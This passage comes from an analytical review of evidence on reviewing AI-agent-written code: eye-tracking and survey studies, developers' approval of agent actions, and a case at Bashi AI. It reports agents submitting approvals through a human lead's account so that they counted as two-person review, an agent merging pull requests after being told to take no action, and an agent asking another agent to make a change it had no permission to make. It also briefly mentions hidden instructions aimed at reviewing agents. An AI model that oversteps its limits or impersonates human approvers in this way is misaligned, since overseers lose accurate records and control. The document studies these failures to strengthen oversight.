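The "same scrutiny" in the paper's title refers to the length of the jumps, which Khojah and colleagues treat as a measure of thoroughness. This measure is doubtful because someone who reads a segment twice makes jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once. The paper also cites a study by Chandrika and colleagues in which reviewers who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. That suggests the extra time could be useful, although reviewers may also keep looking at a bug after finding it.

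It's also unclear whether participants paid extra attention because they believed AI wrote the code. Only the labelled segments had a highlight and a prompt. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some looked back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. A highlighted segment with a colleague's name and a one-line description might have held their attention just as long. A third version of the files with such labels would test this.

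### Labels and decisions

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three experiments on whether a label changes what reviewers approve. The results were mixed.

In the largest study, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision labeled as either human or AI. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

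Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they were labeled as machine-written, but the machine was an automated repair tool that predates today's language models. Tang and colleagues gave 28 students AI-generated code to check and repair. Those who knew the code was AI-generated put more effort into some checks and performed better on some measures.

Singh's result suggests that extra attention to a label may not lead to better decisions. Reviewers in the eye-tracking experiment looked longest at complex labelled code, but Singh's participants accepted more errors in complex code. An experiment that recorded both gaze and the faults people found could test whether looking longer helps.

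### Reading after an AI reviewer

People increasingly review changes that an AI reviewer has already checked, as at the company that doubled its pull requests. The AI review is a useful addition if they still search the rest of the code as carefully as they would have alone, but in the ChatGPT Plus experiment described earlier, reviewers mostly looked where the AI-written review pointed.

Suppose a change has ten defects. The AI review flags six of them, and a person working alone would find half of any set of defects. A reviewer who confirms the six and then searches the rest of the change with their usual care will find two of the other four on average, for a total of eight. A reviewer who looks only at the flagged places will stop at six, although both an AI and a person will be on record as having reviewed the change.

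In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 18 of 200 developers who described how their reviewing had changed said they now use AI to help with reviews. One runs an AI model first to catch common problems, so that people can focus on design. This is a sensible plan, but people may still look mainly at the issues the AI raises. A team could test for this by planting a design flaw that the AI review doesn't mention and counting how many reviewers find it.

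### What reviewers say they trust

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking the same questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by the same researchers, gives identical figures for responses, exclusions and countries. The two papers evidently report one survey, so neither independently confirms the other.

The researchers collected about 3,900 public email addresses of open-source developers, also advertised the survey on LinkedIn, and received 261 responses. If they wrote to every address, fewer than 7 percent of those developers answered, so people with strong opinions about AI may be overrepresented. Nearly half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests.

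| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Runs or inspects tests to check complex logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Blocks approval if part of the change can't be checked in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
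| Approves in that situation and notes the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

About 65 percent trusted AI-authored changes less than human-authored ones, 24 percent trusted both equally and 11 percent trusted AI-authored changes more.

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests for AI-authored changes, but less likely to treat tests as enough reason to approve. Both answers make sense together, because an agent can write a test that repeats its own mistake. If an agent misread the online shop's new rule as "free delivery from £51", it might test an order of £51. The test would pass, but a customer who spent exactly £50 would be wrongly charged for delivery.

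Respondents also relied more on their own reasoning, which is less reassuring. Attentive reviewers often overlooked the planted defects in the experiments described earlier, so a reviewer's reasoning isn't clearly better evidence than a well-chosen test. Respondents were also less likely to say that they check complex logic by simulating it in their heads when the change was AI-authored (46 percent, compared with 56 percent for human-authored changes). They may be reasoning from what happens when they run the code, since they ranked running it as a higher priority for AI-authored changes. But they may also be describing how they believe they should review code more than how they actually do it.

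The survey's design could exaggerate the differences. Each question about human-authored changes came before its AI counterpart on the same page, which invited respondents to compare the two. In practice, a reviewer looks at one change at a time. The side-by-side comparison may be why respondents reported such different standards even though Singh's experiment found no clear effect of a label on decisions. Another possible reason is that Singh changed only the label, while respondents were probably thinking of real pull requests that also differed in size, quality and how well the reviewer knew the author.

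### Who bears the cost of review

An agent can produce a change in minutes, but someone still has to check whether it is right. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when a change arrives without a clear purpose, adequate checks or a person who takes responsibility for it. One respondent objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

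About 78 percent of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. If a change had passed its automated checks, they were less willing to accept it without further explanation when an AI had written it. For refactoring, which reorganizes code without altering what it does, 52 percent were likely to accept a human-authored change on these terms and 20 percent an AI-authored one. For simple cleanup, the figures were 86 and 74 percent. The researchers regard these gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship, partly because the question about AI put more emphasis on human explanation.

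Many respondents avoid the effort of a review by postponing it. About 65 percent were more likely to defer or skip an AI-authored pull request if its description was vague, and 51 percent if it was very large and not clearly broken down. This returns some of the work to the author, who has to explain or split the change before anyone will read it. A heavier workload therefore doesn't always lead to rubber-stamping. Such delays may partly explain the growing queue at Meta. Postponing is easier for a volunteer maintainer than for an employee whose team has a target for merged changes.

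Reviewers don't always defer. Of 128 people who gave usable answers about the effort behind a change, 57 percent said they put more into a review when the author had visibly put work into the code. About 45 percent said reviewing code that seemed to have come straight from a prompt was more like an audit. When AI had written the change, respondents ranked writing feedback lower among the activities that take their time. Such reviews might still catch defects, but they would do less to teach the author or spread knowledge of the code.

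Neither paper measured how long anyone spent reviewing. Respondents used about as many methods to check complex logic in AI-authored changes as in human-authored ones (2.9 and 3.0 on average), so the only evidence that AI-authored changes take more work to review is what reviewers say. The eye tracker did record extra time, but the labelled and unlabelled code was identical, so the result shows how people reacted to the label, not how hard AI-written code is to review.

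One participant in that experiment shows the risk of relying on self-reports. A test manager told Khojah's team that they trusted AI-written code more than human code and gave the AI-written code little attention unless they had time to spare. But eye tracking showed that they spent longer on the labelled segments.

### Approving code without fully understanding it

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they supervise their own coding agents. They recruited participants through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each could receive six dollars.

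The payment probably attracted people who weren't really answering the questions. Of 583 submissions, Wu's team removed 122 for problems such as duplicate answers and failed attention checks. They removed another 251 that took less than 13 minutes, and seven more after reading suspicious answers closely. One of the seven had a reply beginning "A strong survey response would be:", which looks like text copied from a chatbot. Strict screening was sensible, but it may have excluded some fast, honest respondents. All 251 quick submissions came from the social media group, and the main results were in the same direction in both groups.

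To review agent-written code, 63 percent of the developers compared it with the requirements, 56 percent inspected diffs and 38 percent relied on automated tests. 140 of 202 (69 percent) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce, but 105 (52 percent) said they carefully reviewed most or all of it. At least 43 must have given both answers, so for some developers a careful review apparently doesn't mean reading every line.

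Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This is close to an admission of rubber-stamping, though a reviewer can examine a change seriously and still not understand all of it. Like Doğan and Tüzün's survey, this one doesn't measure what share of approvals were perfunctory.

People who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to say they approved such code, as were people who found approval requests and other interruptions demanding. Both correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.22). Mental strain may lead to less careful approval, but people who don't understand the code may also find supervision more tiring.

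### Approving an action

A developer who works with an agent gives two kinds of approval. They accept its code, and they let it take actions as it works, such as running a command, opening a file or connecting to an outside service.

Suppose an agent is changing the shop's free-delivery rule and asks for permission to run a command that resets the test database. The developer clicks "Approve", but the command points to the live database and deletes the day's orders. The agent then opens a pull request with one correct line of code. Even a careful reviewer could not tell from that line that the orders are gone.

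Code reviewers can reread a finished change before the merge, and the team can usually revert it afterwards. Someone approving an agent's action has to predict its effects in the middle of a task, and the action happens as soon as they approve it and may be impossible to undo. If the agent reads a file of passwords and sends them elsewhere, the code diff won't show it.

Wu and colleagues asked respondents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 64 (61 percent) often approved at least one type without close review. The figure for other respondents was 67 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant, so careful code review did not clearly predict careful review of actions.

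The 61 percent includes developers who often approved just one of the seven types of action without close review, so it is higher than the figure for any single type. The highest of those was 36 percent of the whole sample, for access to the internet or other outside tools. As Wu's team acknowledge, quickly approving a familiar, harmless command can be reasonable. Reading passwords or other sensitive files is harder to dismiss as harmless, and 21 percent of the sample often approved it without close review.

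Developers who inspected diffs were more careful than others about four types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Developers who gave their agents more independence tended to check the agents' actions less. This is worrying if the most independent agents can also do the most damage, though the survey didn't cover any resulting damage.

Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The survey was taken at one time, so it can't show whether developers learned of the incidents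 before or after they began approving actions without close review. Some may have learned of them because their own lax approvals caused them.

Only 20 percent of respondents said they log or audit what their agents do. A colleague who reviews the finished pull request may therefore have no record of which commands the agent ran or whether anyone read them before approving them.

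## What an approval of agent-written code can show, and how teams can strengthen it

An agent that works through a developer's GitHub account can also use that account to approve pull requests. At Bashi AI, a London startup, agents submitted the only valid approval for 71 of 263 merges, and GitHub recorded all 71 as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. Teams can make clear who approved a change by giving agents their own accounts and counting only people's approvals. Ensuring that those people examined the code is harder, because agents can write more than reviewers have time to read.

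### The approvals at Bashi AI

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) is an account of the case by the technical lead whose account the agents used. Bashi AI makes software that helps credit funds analyse borrowers' financial documents. It was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company controls its systems and protects clients' data. SOC 2 doesn't require a second person to review every change, but Bashi AI planned to offer approvals from a second person as evidence of control.

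Manji and two engineers merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. He linked 657 of them (84 percent) to agents. Of these, 229 carried an agent's marker, and the other 428 came from his own account without one. He counted the unmarked ones because his many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, opened nearly all his pull requests.

The sessions used Manji's account, which could approve changes, merge them and alter the branch protection settings. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, usually through a script that first confirmed that every automated check had passed. Another ran the merges.

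Enforcement of the approval rule had lapsed for some earlier merges, but it was continuous on the main branch from 3 October. The table shows whose approval each merge after that date relied on, excluding automatic updates to third-party software.

| Account that approved | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
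| The lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's, marked as agent-written | 57 |
| The lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's, unmarked | 14 |
| Total | | 263 |

In at least 57 merges, an agent worked on the code and an agent submitted the approval, but the record showed one person checking another's work.

### Rechecking every merge

Manji didn't assume that GitHub had enforced the rule. He recomputed the evidence for each merge from the platform's records, and a merge passed if it met three conditions:

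1. Before the merge, an account other than the author's had approved the final version of the change.
2. That approval was the reviewer's latest review, and nobody had cancelled it.
3. Of the required test runs on that version that started before the merge, the latest had also finished before it, and had passed.

These conditions rule out late commits, because the approval and the tests must both apply to the merged version. They also expose merges made while enforcement was off. Checking all 786 pull requests took only about a thousand requests to GitHub, so a team could run the check every night.

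All 263 merges into the main branch passed the check, including the 71 that relied on an agent's approval. The check can confirm that an account approved the right version at the right time, but not who was using the account.

On 14 October, an agent merged seven of eight pull requests that built on one another in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request in the chain, so six were merged into working branches without an approval or a test run for their latest version. The rule didn't cover these branches, so the agent didn't break it. The combined change later reached the main branch with a fresh approval and passing tests. GitHub's history attributes all seven merges to the technical lead.

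One engineer approved the eight pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. One of the engineers told Manji that agents draft such reviews and the engineer checks what they found, so a review's length is weak evidence of how closely a person read the code. A metric that counts comments would still rate these reviews as thorough. The engineer who approved the pull requests might also have read the changes before those ten minutes began.

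### Why 71 unknown deciders are not 71 missing decisions

A person may have decided to accept some of the 71 changes. Manji says he made some of the decisions on the engineers' pull requests himself and had a session submit them. He left the others to sessions he had told to review the code as adversaries. He didn't record which were which, and GitHub stores the same fields for both, so the number of human decisions among the 71 could be almost anything from none to all.

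Even if Manji made the decision himself, that wouldn't prove he had read the code, since he might have relied on a session's summary. An agent might search carefully for defects before approving the code, but its approval still wouldn't meet the purpose of a two-person rule.

Manji had transcripts only from his own computer, so he couldn't check whether agents had also submitted approvals for the other 192 merges through the engineers' accounts.

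Manji's position gave him access to transcripts that an outside researcher would rarely see, and his main finding is unflattering to him. But he also directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and used Claude to help analyse the data and write the paper. He relies on memory for his statement that he made some of the decisions. The case covers one small company and only two weeks of consistent enforcement. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product, but no auditor had yet assessed the approvals.

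### What the two engineers said they read

Manji asked both engineers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests. One chose 4. The other chose 3 and explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

This engineer's review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft a review. The engineer checks their findings, edits or accepts the text, and decides whether to block the change. The other engineer checks the agent-written tests and looks for needless complexity. An engineer who mainly checks an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed, as the earlier experiment with ChatGPT's reviews suggested.

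Both engineers said that review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One ran a new test five times, and it failed three times even though it had passed the automated check. The team fixed it before the merge. The other engineer gave the example of testing boundary values, which could catch an error in how the online shop handles a £50 order.

They found the least value in reading a diff on its own or approving it again after a routine update. In less than three weeks, GitHub had cancelled 106 approvals because the pull request had changed after the approval. In 29 of those cases, the only change was an update from the main branch. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort". Such an approval can be reasonable, but on GitHub it looks the same as an approval after a first reading.

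The same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both pull requests without the fix.

Only two people answered these questions, and Manji is their manager, so they may have been reluctant to criticize the process or admit to careless reviews.

### How long would it take to read everything?

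Manji describes one typical merge, a pull request with 922 changed lines. At 400 lines an hour, the pace suggested by the Cisco data, reading it would take a reviewer 2.3 hours. On days when an engineer at Bashi AI approved anything, the median number of approvals was 6.5. At 2.3 hours each, those would take 15 hours.

| Reading speed | One change of 922 lines | 6.5 such changes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 4.6 hours | 30 hours |
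| 400 lines an hour | 2.3 hours | 15 hours |
| 1,000 lines an hour | 55 minutes | 6 hours |

The last row uses an assumption by Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, that an engineer can thoroughly review 500 lines in 30 minutes. That is two and a half times the pace Cisco suggested, and Cohen doubted that anyone going faster than this was looking at the code at all.

The 15 hours are an illustration, not a measurement, of the engineers' workload. The 922-line change was close to the median size only among pull requests with an agent's marker, a branch update and an engineer's approval. Other changes may have been much smaller. Some of the 922 lines may have been tests or generated files that a reviewer could reasonably skim. The pace comes from code that people wrote, and agent-written code might be faster or slower to read.

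A different calculation doesn't depend on the size of one example. At 400 lines an hour, an engineer who only reviewed code for eight hours could read 3,200 lines, or 6.5 changes of about 490 lines each. With two hours a day for review, the changes could average only about 120 lines. If they were usually larger than that, the engineers couldn't have read every line at the recommended pace, which fits what one of them said.

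### What supports each practice

Several practices could make an approval more informative or help reviewers find more problems, but some have much more evidence behind them than others.

| Practice | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller changes | Reviewers may miss more in large changes | Several observational studies, but no agreed size |
| A cap on review load | Reviewers run out of time | Arithmetic; no trial |
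| Close reading of risky changes | Reviewers spend time on safe changes | Company records, without a random comparison |
| Checks against something outside the diff | Wrong code can look right | Engineers' accounts and a few known cases |
| Separate identities for agents | An agent's approval looks like a person's | Follows from how the platform works; Bashi AI hasn't tried it |
| Not counting the requester's approval | One person can request and approve a change | Follows from the purpose of a two-person rule |
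| A stated meaning for each approval | Nobody knows what the reviewer checked | Untested |

### Smaller changes and a limit on the load

The studies of human reviewers described earlier generally favour smaller changes, but figures from Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* are a reason not to expect too much from splitting. The company's AI reviewer found an average of 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of fewer than 50, which is less than 7.5 per thousand lines in the large changes and more than 10 in the small ones. These figures count only the issues the reviewer found, and large changes may contain more routine code, but they don't suggest that code becomes safer when it arrives in small pieces. If splitting helps, it is probably because reviewers understand each piece better.

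How a team splits the work also matters. Bristowe points out in *Code review is theater now* that splitting a 40,000-line change into 4,000 ten-line diffs wouldn't show the reviewer whether the whole change was a good idea. Bristowe works for a company that sells deployment software, but the objection is sound. It is better for each pull request to have one purpose and an explanation of it. In the shop, the new delivery rule, its test and the sentence on the basket page belong in one pull request, even though separating them would make three smaller diffs.

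Many authors already leave out the explanation. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites a survey of 911 Microsoft developers in which only 26 percent always wrote a detailed description of the code under review. If teams required one, an author who uses an agent could produce it with little effort, but would have to make sure it was true.

A cap on each reviewer's load makes sense because nobody can read more than time allows. According to Houck, developers would ideally spend about 7 percent of their time on review. In a 40-hour week that is 2.8 hours, enough for about 1,100 lines at the Cisco pace, or little more than one pull request like Manji's example. The cap should apply to hours or lines, because under a limit on approvals that pull request would count the same as a corrected typo.

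No study described here tested whether such a cap makes reviewers more thorough. A cap could also leave useful changes waiting, or encourage people to merge them some other way. Meta instead limits the supply of agent-written changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* describes daily caps of 10 to 2,000 changes for each runbook, a stored prompt that tells an agent how to make one kind of change. These caps stop one runbook from flooding the system, but a cap of 2,000 would not help a person who had to read all those changes.

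### Close reading for risky changes

If reviewers can't read everything, a team has to choose what they read closely. Meta predicts which changes are most likely to cause production incidents and gives an example in which flagging 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of the harmful ones. If 100 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, the 1,000 flagged changes would contain 60 of them, whereas 1,000 chosen at random would contain about 10. If close reading catches half of the harmful changes it covers, it would prevent 30 incidents instead of about 5.

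The other 40 harmful changes would still be among the 9,000 that got less attention. Meta adds further checks before it merges anything automatically, including a review by a language model and, for runbooks, a record of 60 days without an incident. Experts also examined the incidents caused by changes that had gone through the system. A footnote seems to mean that they thought a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That supports automatic approval for these low-risk changes, but the experts were judging after the fact.

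Misjudging which changes need close review can cause serious problems. Athena Intelligence, an AI company, has a senior person review changes to its database structure and gives mechanical changes a quick pass. It traces its first production incident since adopting agents to a change wrongly treated as mechanical. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. A rule based on size would have let that change through without close review.

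A team should therefore sort changes by what could go wrong and how hard the damage would be to undo. It should also have people read a random sample of the changes it considers safe. Otherwise, it would learn about its sorting errors only from failures.

### Checks against something outside the diff

The engineers at Bashi AI recommended these checks from experience. Manji could trace two of one engineer's discoveries in the records: the test that failed three times out of five and the misleading figure. This is weak evidence of how often such checks succeed, but the checks can reveal problems that aren't in the diff, such as the false sentence on the basket page.

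They also take time, and a team can free up some of it by having software do the mechanical checks. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) used AI agents to study one open-source team. The agents turned thousands of old review comments into 57 checks, applied them to about 500 recent pull requests, and then looked at whether reviewers, including AI reviewers, had raised each problem the checks found.

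| Kind of problem | Raised in review | Raised by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Needs judgement | 75% | 43% |
| Style | 32% | 22% |
| Missing tests | 14% | 9% |
| Suitable for an automatic check | 10% | 5% |

The contrast between the rows suggests that reviewers are a poor substitute for automatic checks. It doesn't show that reviewers are good at judgement, because the agents had derived the checks from the same reviewers' comments and could see their comments on each change.

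Missing these problems caused no obvious harm. Of the 345 missed problems that Cate could follow, 20 preceded a later fix to the same lines, compared with about 17 expected at the rate for other new code in the same changes. The follow-up lasted six weeks at most and counted only fixes, so it would not have detected code that was only hard to maintain. Still, the result is a reason for a reviewer to spend an hour placing a £50 order in the shop instead of looking for unused code.

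### Whose approval counts

Giving each agent a separate identity would show which approvals came from agents. This wouldn't be enough, because on GitHub an account that can open a pull request can also review one. Since September 2026, GitHub's own AI reviewer has been able to give approvals that count towards the required number. Manji therefore proposes listing only people as code owners and requiring one of them to approve. Agents could still comment and approve, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy this rule.

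The list works only if agents can't use the listed people's accounts or change the rule. A written instruction isn't a dependable barrier, since an agent at Bashi AI merged two pull requests after Manji had told it to do research and take no action. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes a similar case, in which an agent that investigated failures had no permission to change code, so it asked another agent that did to make the fix. A person caught this at a review step. Clinton concludes that an agent's limits have to include which other agents it can reach.

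When a developer's agent opens a pull request from the developer's account, GitHub treats the developer as the author and won't accept the developer's approval. If the agent has its own account, GitHub treats the agent as the author, so the developer who asked for the change could approve it as a second person unless the team excludes the requester's approval. GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval on pull requests from its own coding agent.

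Barring the requester from approving would probably not have stopped the 71 merges at Bashi AI. The engineers' accounts had opened those pull requests, so the engineers were presumably the requesters, while the approvals came from the lead's account. The merges were possible because an agent could submit the lead's approval. A team needs both rules, because each blocks a case that the other allows.

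Barring the requester from approving the change is a burden for small teams, and a developer working alone would need someone else to approve every change. The rule is worthwhile if the aim is to prevent one person from altering the software unnoticed, but it is harder to justify for a hobby project.

### Saying what an approval means

A person's approval might mean that the reviewer read every line, checked an agent's findings, or only agreed that the team should make the change. Manji recommends that teams state which they intend. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant that the engineer had validated the agents' findings and accepted the change.

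For the shop, a reviewer could write, "I read the changed line, placed an order for exactly £50 and looked at the basket page. I didn't check other currencies." The note takes less than a minute to write and shows colleagues what remains unchecked. It also makes a second reading fairer, because the team can judge the reviewer against what they said they checked.

A reviewer could make a false statement or have an agent write it. A more detailed approval isn't better evidence if the agent could have produced all of it. Manji suggests the decision come from an identity that no agent can use. He also says a reviewer who has a condition should request changes instead of approving, which would have prevented the two merges that lacked the agreed fix.

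Bashi AI hadn't adopted most of these measures when Manji wrote the paper. Three days after the study ended, its agents were still using the lead's account. He planned to separate their identities before the audit and to tell the auditor about the approvals agents had submitted.

### Should a person still read every line?

Some developers think teams should stop reading code line by line and rely on tests, specifications and monitoring. Their best arguments are that there isn't time for it, as the estimate for Bashi AI suggests, and that attentive reviewers miss many defects anyway. In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus adds that compulsory human approval of agent-written code gives only an appearance of assurance. He would have independent agents review each change, with automatic reports on tests and security. People would approve only high-risk changes, new designs and code for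 which the law requires a named person.

Part of his evidence is weak. He writes that reviews of agent-written code become rubber stamps in practice, but he cites a study from 2015, long before coding agents. The repository records from 2026 are more mixed. The argument about time doesn't depend on that claim, though, and it gets stronger as agents write more code.

Those who want people to keep reading the code reply that somebody still has to check the tests and specifications. One engineer quoted in Thoughtworks' *Where does the rigor go?* would rather review code than a specification, because code at least shows what the system does. If the shop's specification requires only that delivery be free on orders of £50 or more, an agent can meet it and pass every test while leaving the false sentence on the basket page.

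The other side answers that a person could also miss that sentence in the diff, and that tests are shorter. The same article suggests reading 200 lines of tests when nobody can read 10,000 lines of code. At 400 lines an hour, the tests would take half an hour and the code 25 hours. But reading the tests instead saves work only if they cover what matters, which may be hard to judge from the tests alone.

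Reviewing agents may share the blind spots of the agents that wrote the code. If three reviewers each miss 30 percent of defects, 2.7 percent get past all three when their misses are independent, but 30 percent do when they all miss the same ones. Monperrus accepts this risk and suggests using different models, and specialist ones for security. Clinton says that Anthropic's narrowly focused review agents don't share biases and blind spots, but gives no measurement of how much their misses overlap. An attacker could also hide instructions for the reviewing agent in the code, and Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this.

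The best argument for keeping people involved is about responsibility and understanding more than finding bugs. Houck emphasizes that reviews spread knowledge and a sense of shared ownership, and reports that developers don't want AI to take final accountability. Someone who has never looked at a system will struggle to repair it when it fails. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Cat Wu of Anthropic's Claude Code team said engineers were still expected, "for now", to understand every line an agent wrote, both so that they could fix failures and to prevent unknown security flaws.

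Monperrus replies that agents can write an explanation whenever a developer needs one, and that questions of ethics and overall design belong in earlier stages of a project. Thoughtworks suggests that senior and junior engineers work together with an agent, so that they learn while the code is being written. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither source gives evidence that developers would understand the system as well as they do after reviewing its code.

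A person can also be responsible for a change without reading every line of it. Osmani used to advise developers to review all generated code. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), he says he now thinks that every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that this person doesn't always have to read all the code. Osmani helps build a coding tool and says he isn't neutral. Under his approach, a person can still be formally responsible for a decision without knowing enough to make it well. The approvals at Bashi AI show how easily a team can lose track of who that person even is.

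The two sides partly agree. Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, and Osmani accepts that agents can do most of the review for some others. They differ mainly on ordinary changes, where Osmani wants a person to own each decision and Monperrus thinks an agent's approval is enough. According to Osmani, how fast a team can stop reading code depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure that the checks miss. The shop can correct a false sentence in minutes but can't easily recover a day's deleted orders, so it has more reason to read code that touches the order database.

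### How AI companies review their own agents' code

Anthropic and OpenAI have described how they review code their own agents write. Both sell coding agents, so they benefit if customers believe agents can do much of the reviewing. Neither account includes an independent test.

Clinton reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes about 80 percent of the company's merged code. Several agents review each pull request. The company sorts its code by risk, and some entire codebases require strict human approval. For other code, it allows automatic approvals, logs the reasons for each one and has people examine a sample weighted towards risky changes. A new AI reviewer starts by posting comments for a person to approve, and staff test it by trying to get malicious changes past it.

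Cat Wu described a similar division in an interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). For the most critical changes to Claude Code, the person responsible for that part of the code reviews everything manually. Claude alone reviews many changes to the outer parts of the product. The team took more than six months to reach this point. It began with human review of everything, and stopped human review of particular files once it believed the AI reviewer was catching all the problems there. After an incident, the team adds the change that caused it to a set of tests for future versions of the AI reviewer.

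That process is more careful than trusting the agent, but "all the problems" can only mean the problems somebody noticed. Clinton reports that Anthropic's automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. Human reviewers may have missed many of the rest too, since those bugs reached users.

Accounts from Anthropic differ on whether a person approves every change. Osmani, who describes the company's practice "from the inside", writes that a person still approves what merges and decides how closely to read it. Wu and Clinton describe changes that reach the codebase with only automated review. These accounts may cover different products or different months. According to Manji, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it merges more than 30,000 changes a day, and that its engineers review the intent of a change instead of every line.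 Spending one minute on each of 30,000 changes would take 500 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 60 people.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product at OpenAI for which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all the code, tests and documentation. People may review its pull requests but don't have to, and agents do almost all the reviewing. A team that began with three engineers produced about a million lines of code in five months. Reading each line once at 400 lines an hour would have taken 2,500 hours, nearly all the working time of three people over that period.

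The team replaced some of the reading with strict automatic rules about how parts of the program may depend on one another. Agents also run the program to check their own fixes. Before it automated the clean-up, the team spent every Friday removing what it called "AI slop", which used up some of the time saved on review. Lopopolo argues that fixing mistakes later takes little effort when agents work this fast, but says the approach would be irresponsible on a project with less output.

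The product was an internal test version, with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers. A mistake there probably does less harm than one in a bank's payment system. *Harness Engineering*, a response on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, favours directing human input to where it matters most instead of trying to eliminate it. Lopopolo warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment in tools and rules. He also says his team doesn't yet know whether a program written entirely by agents will keep a coherent design over several years.
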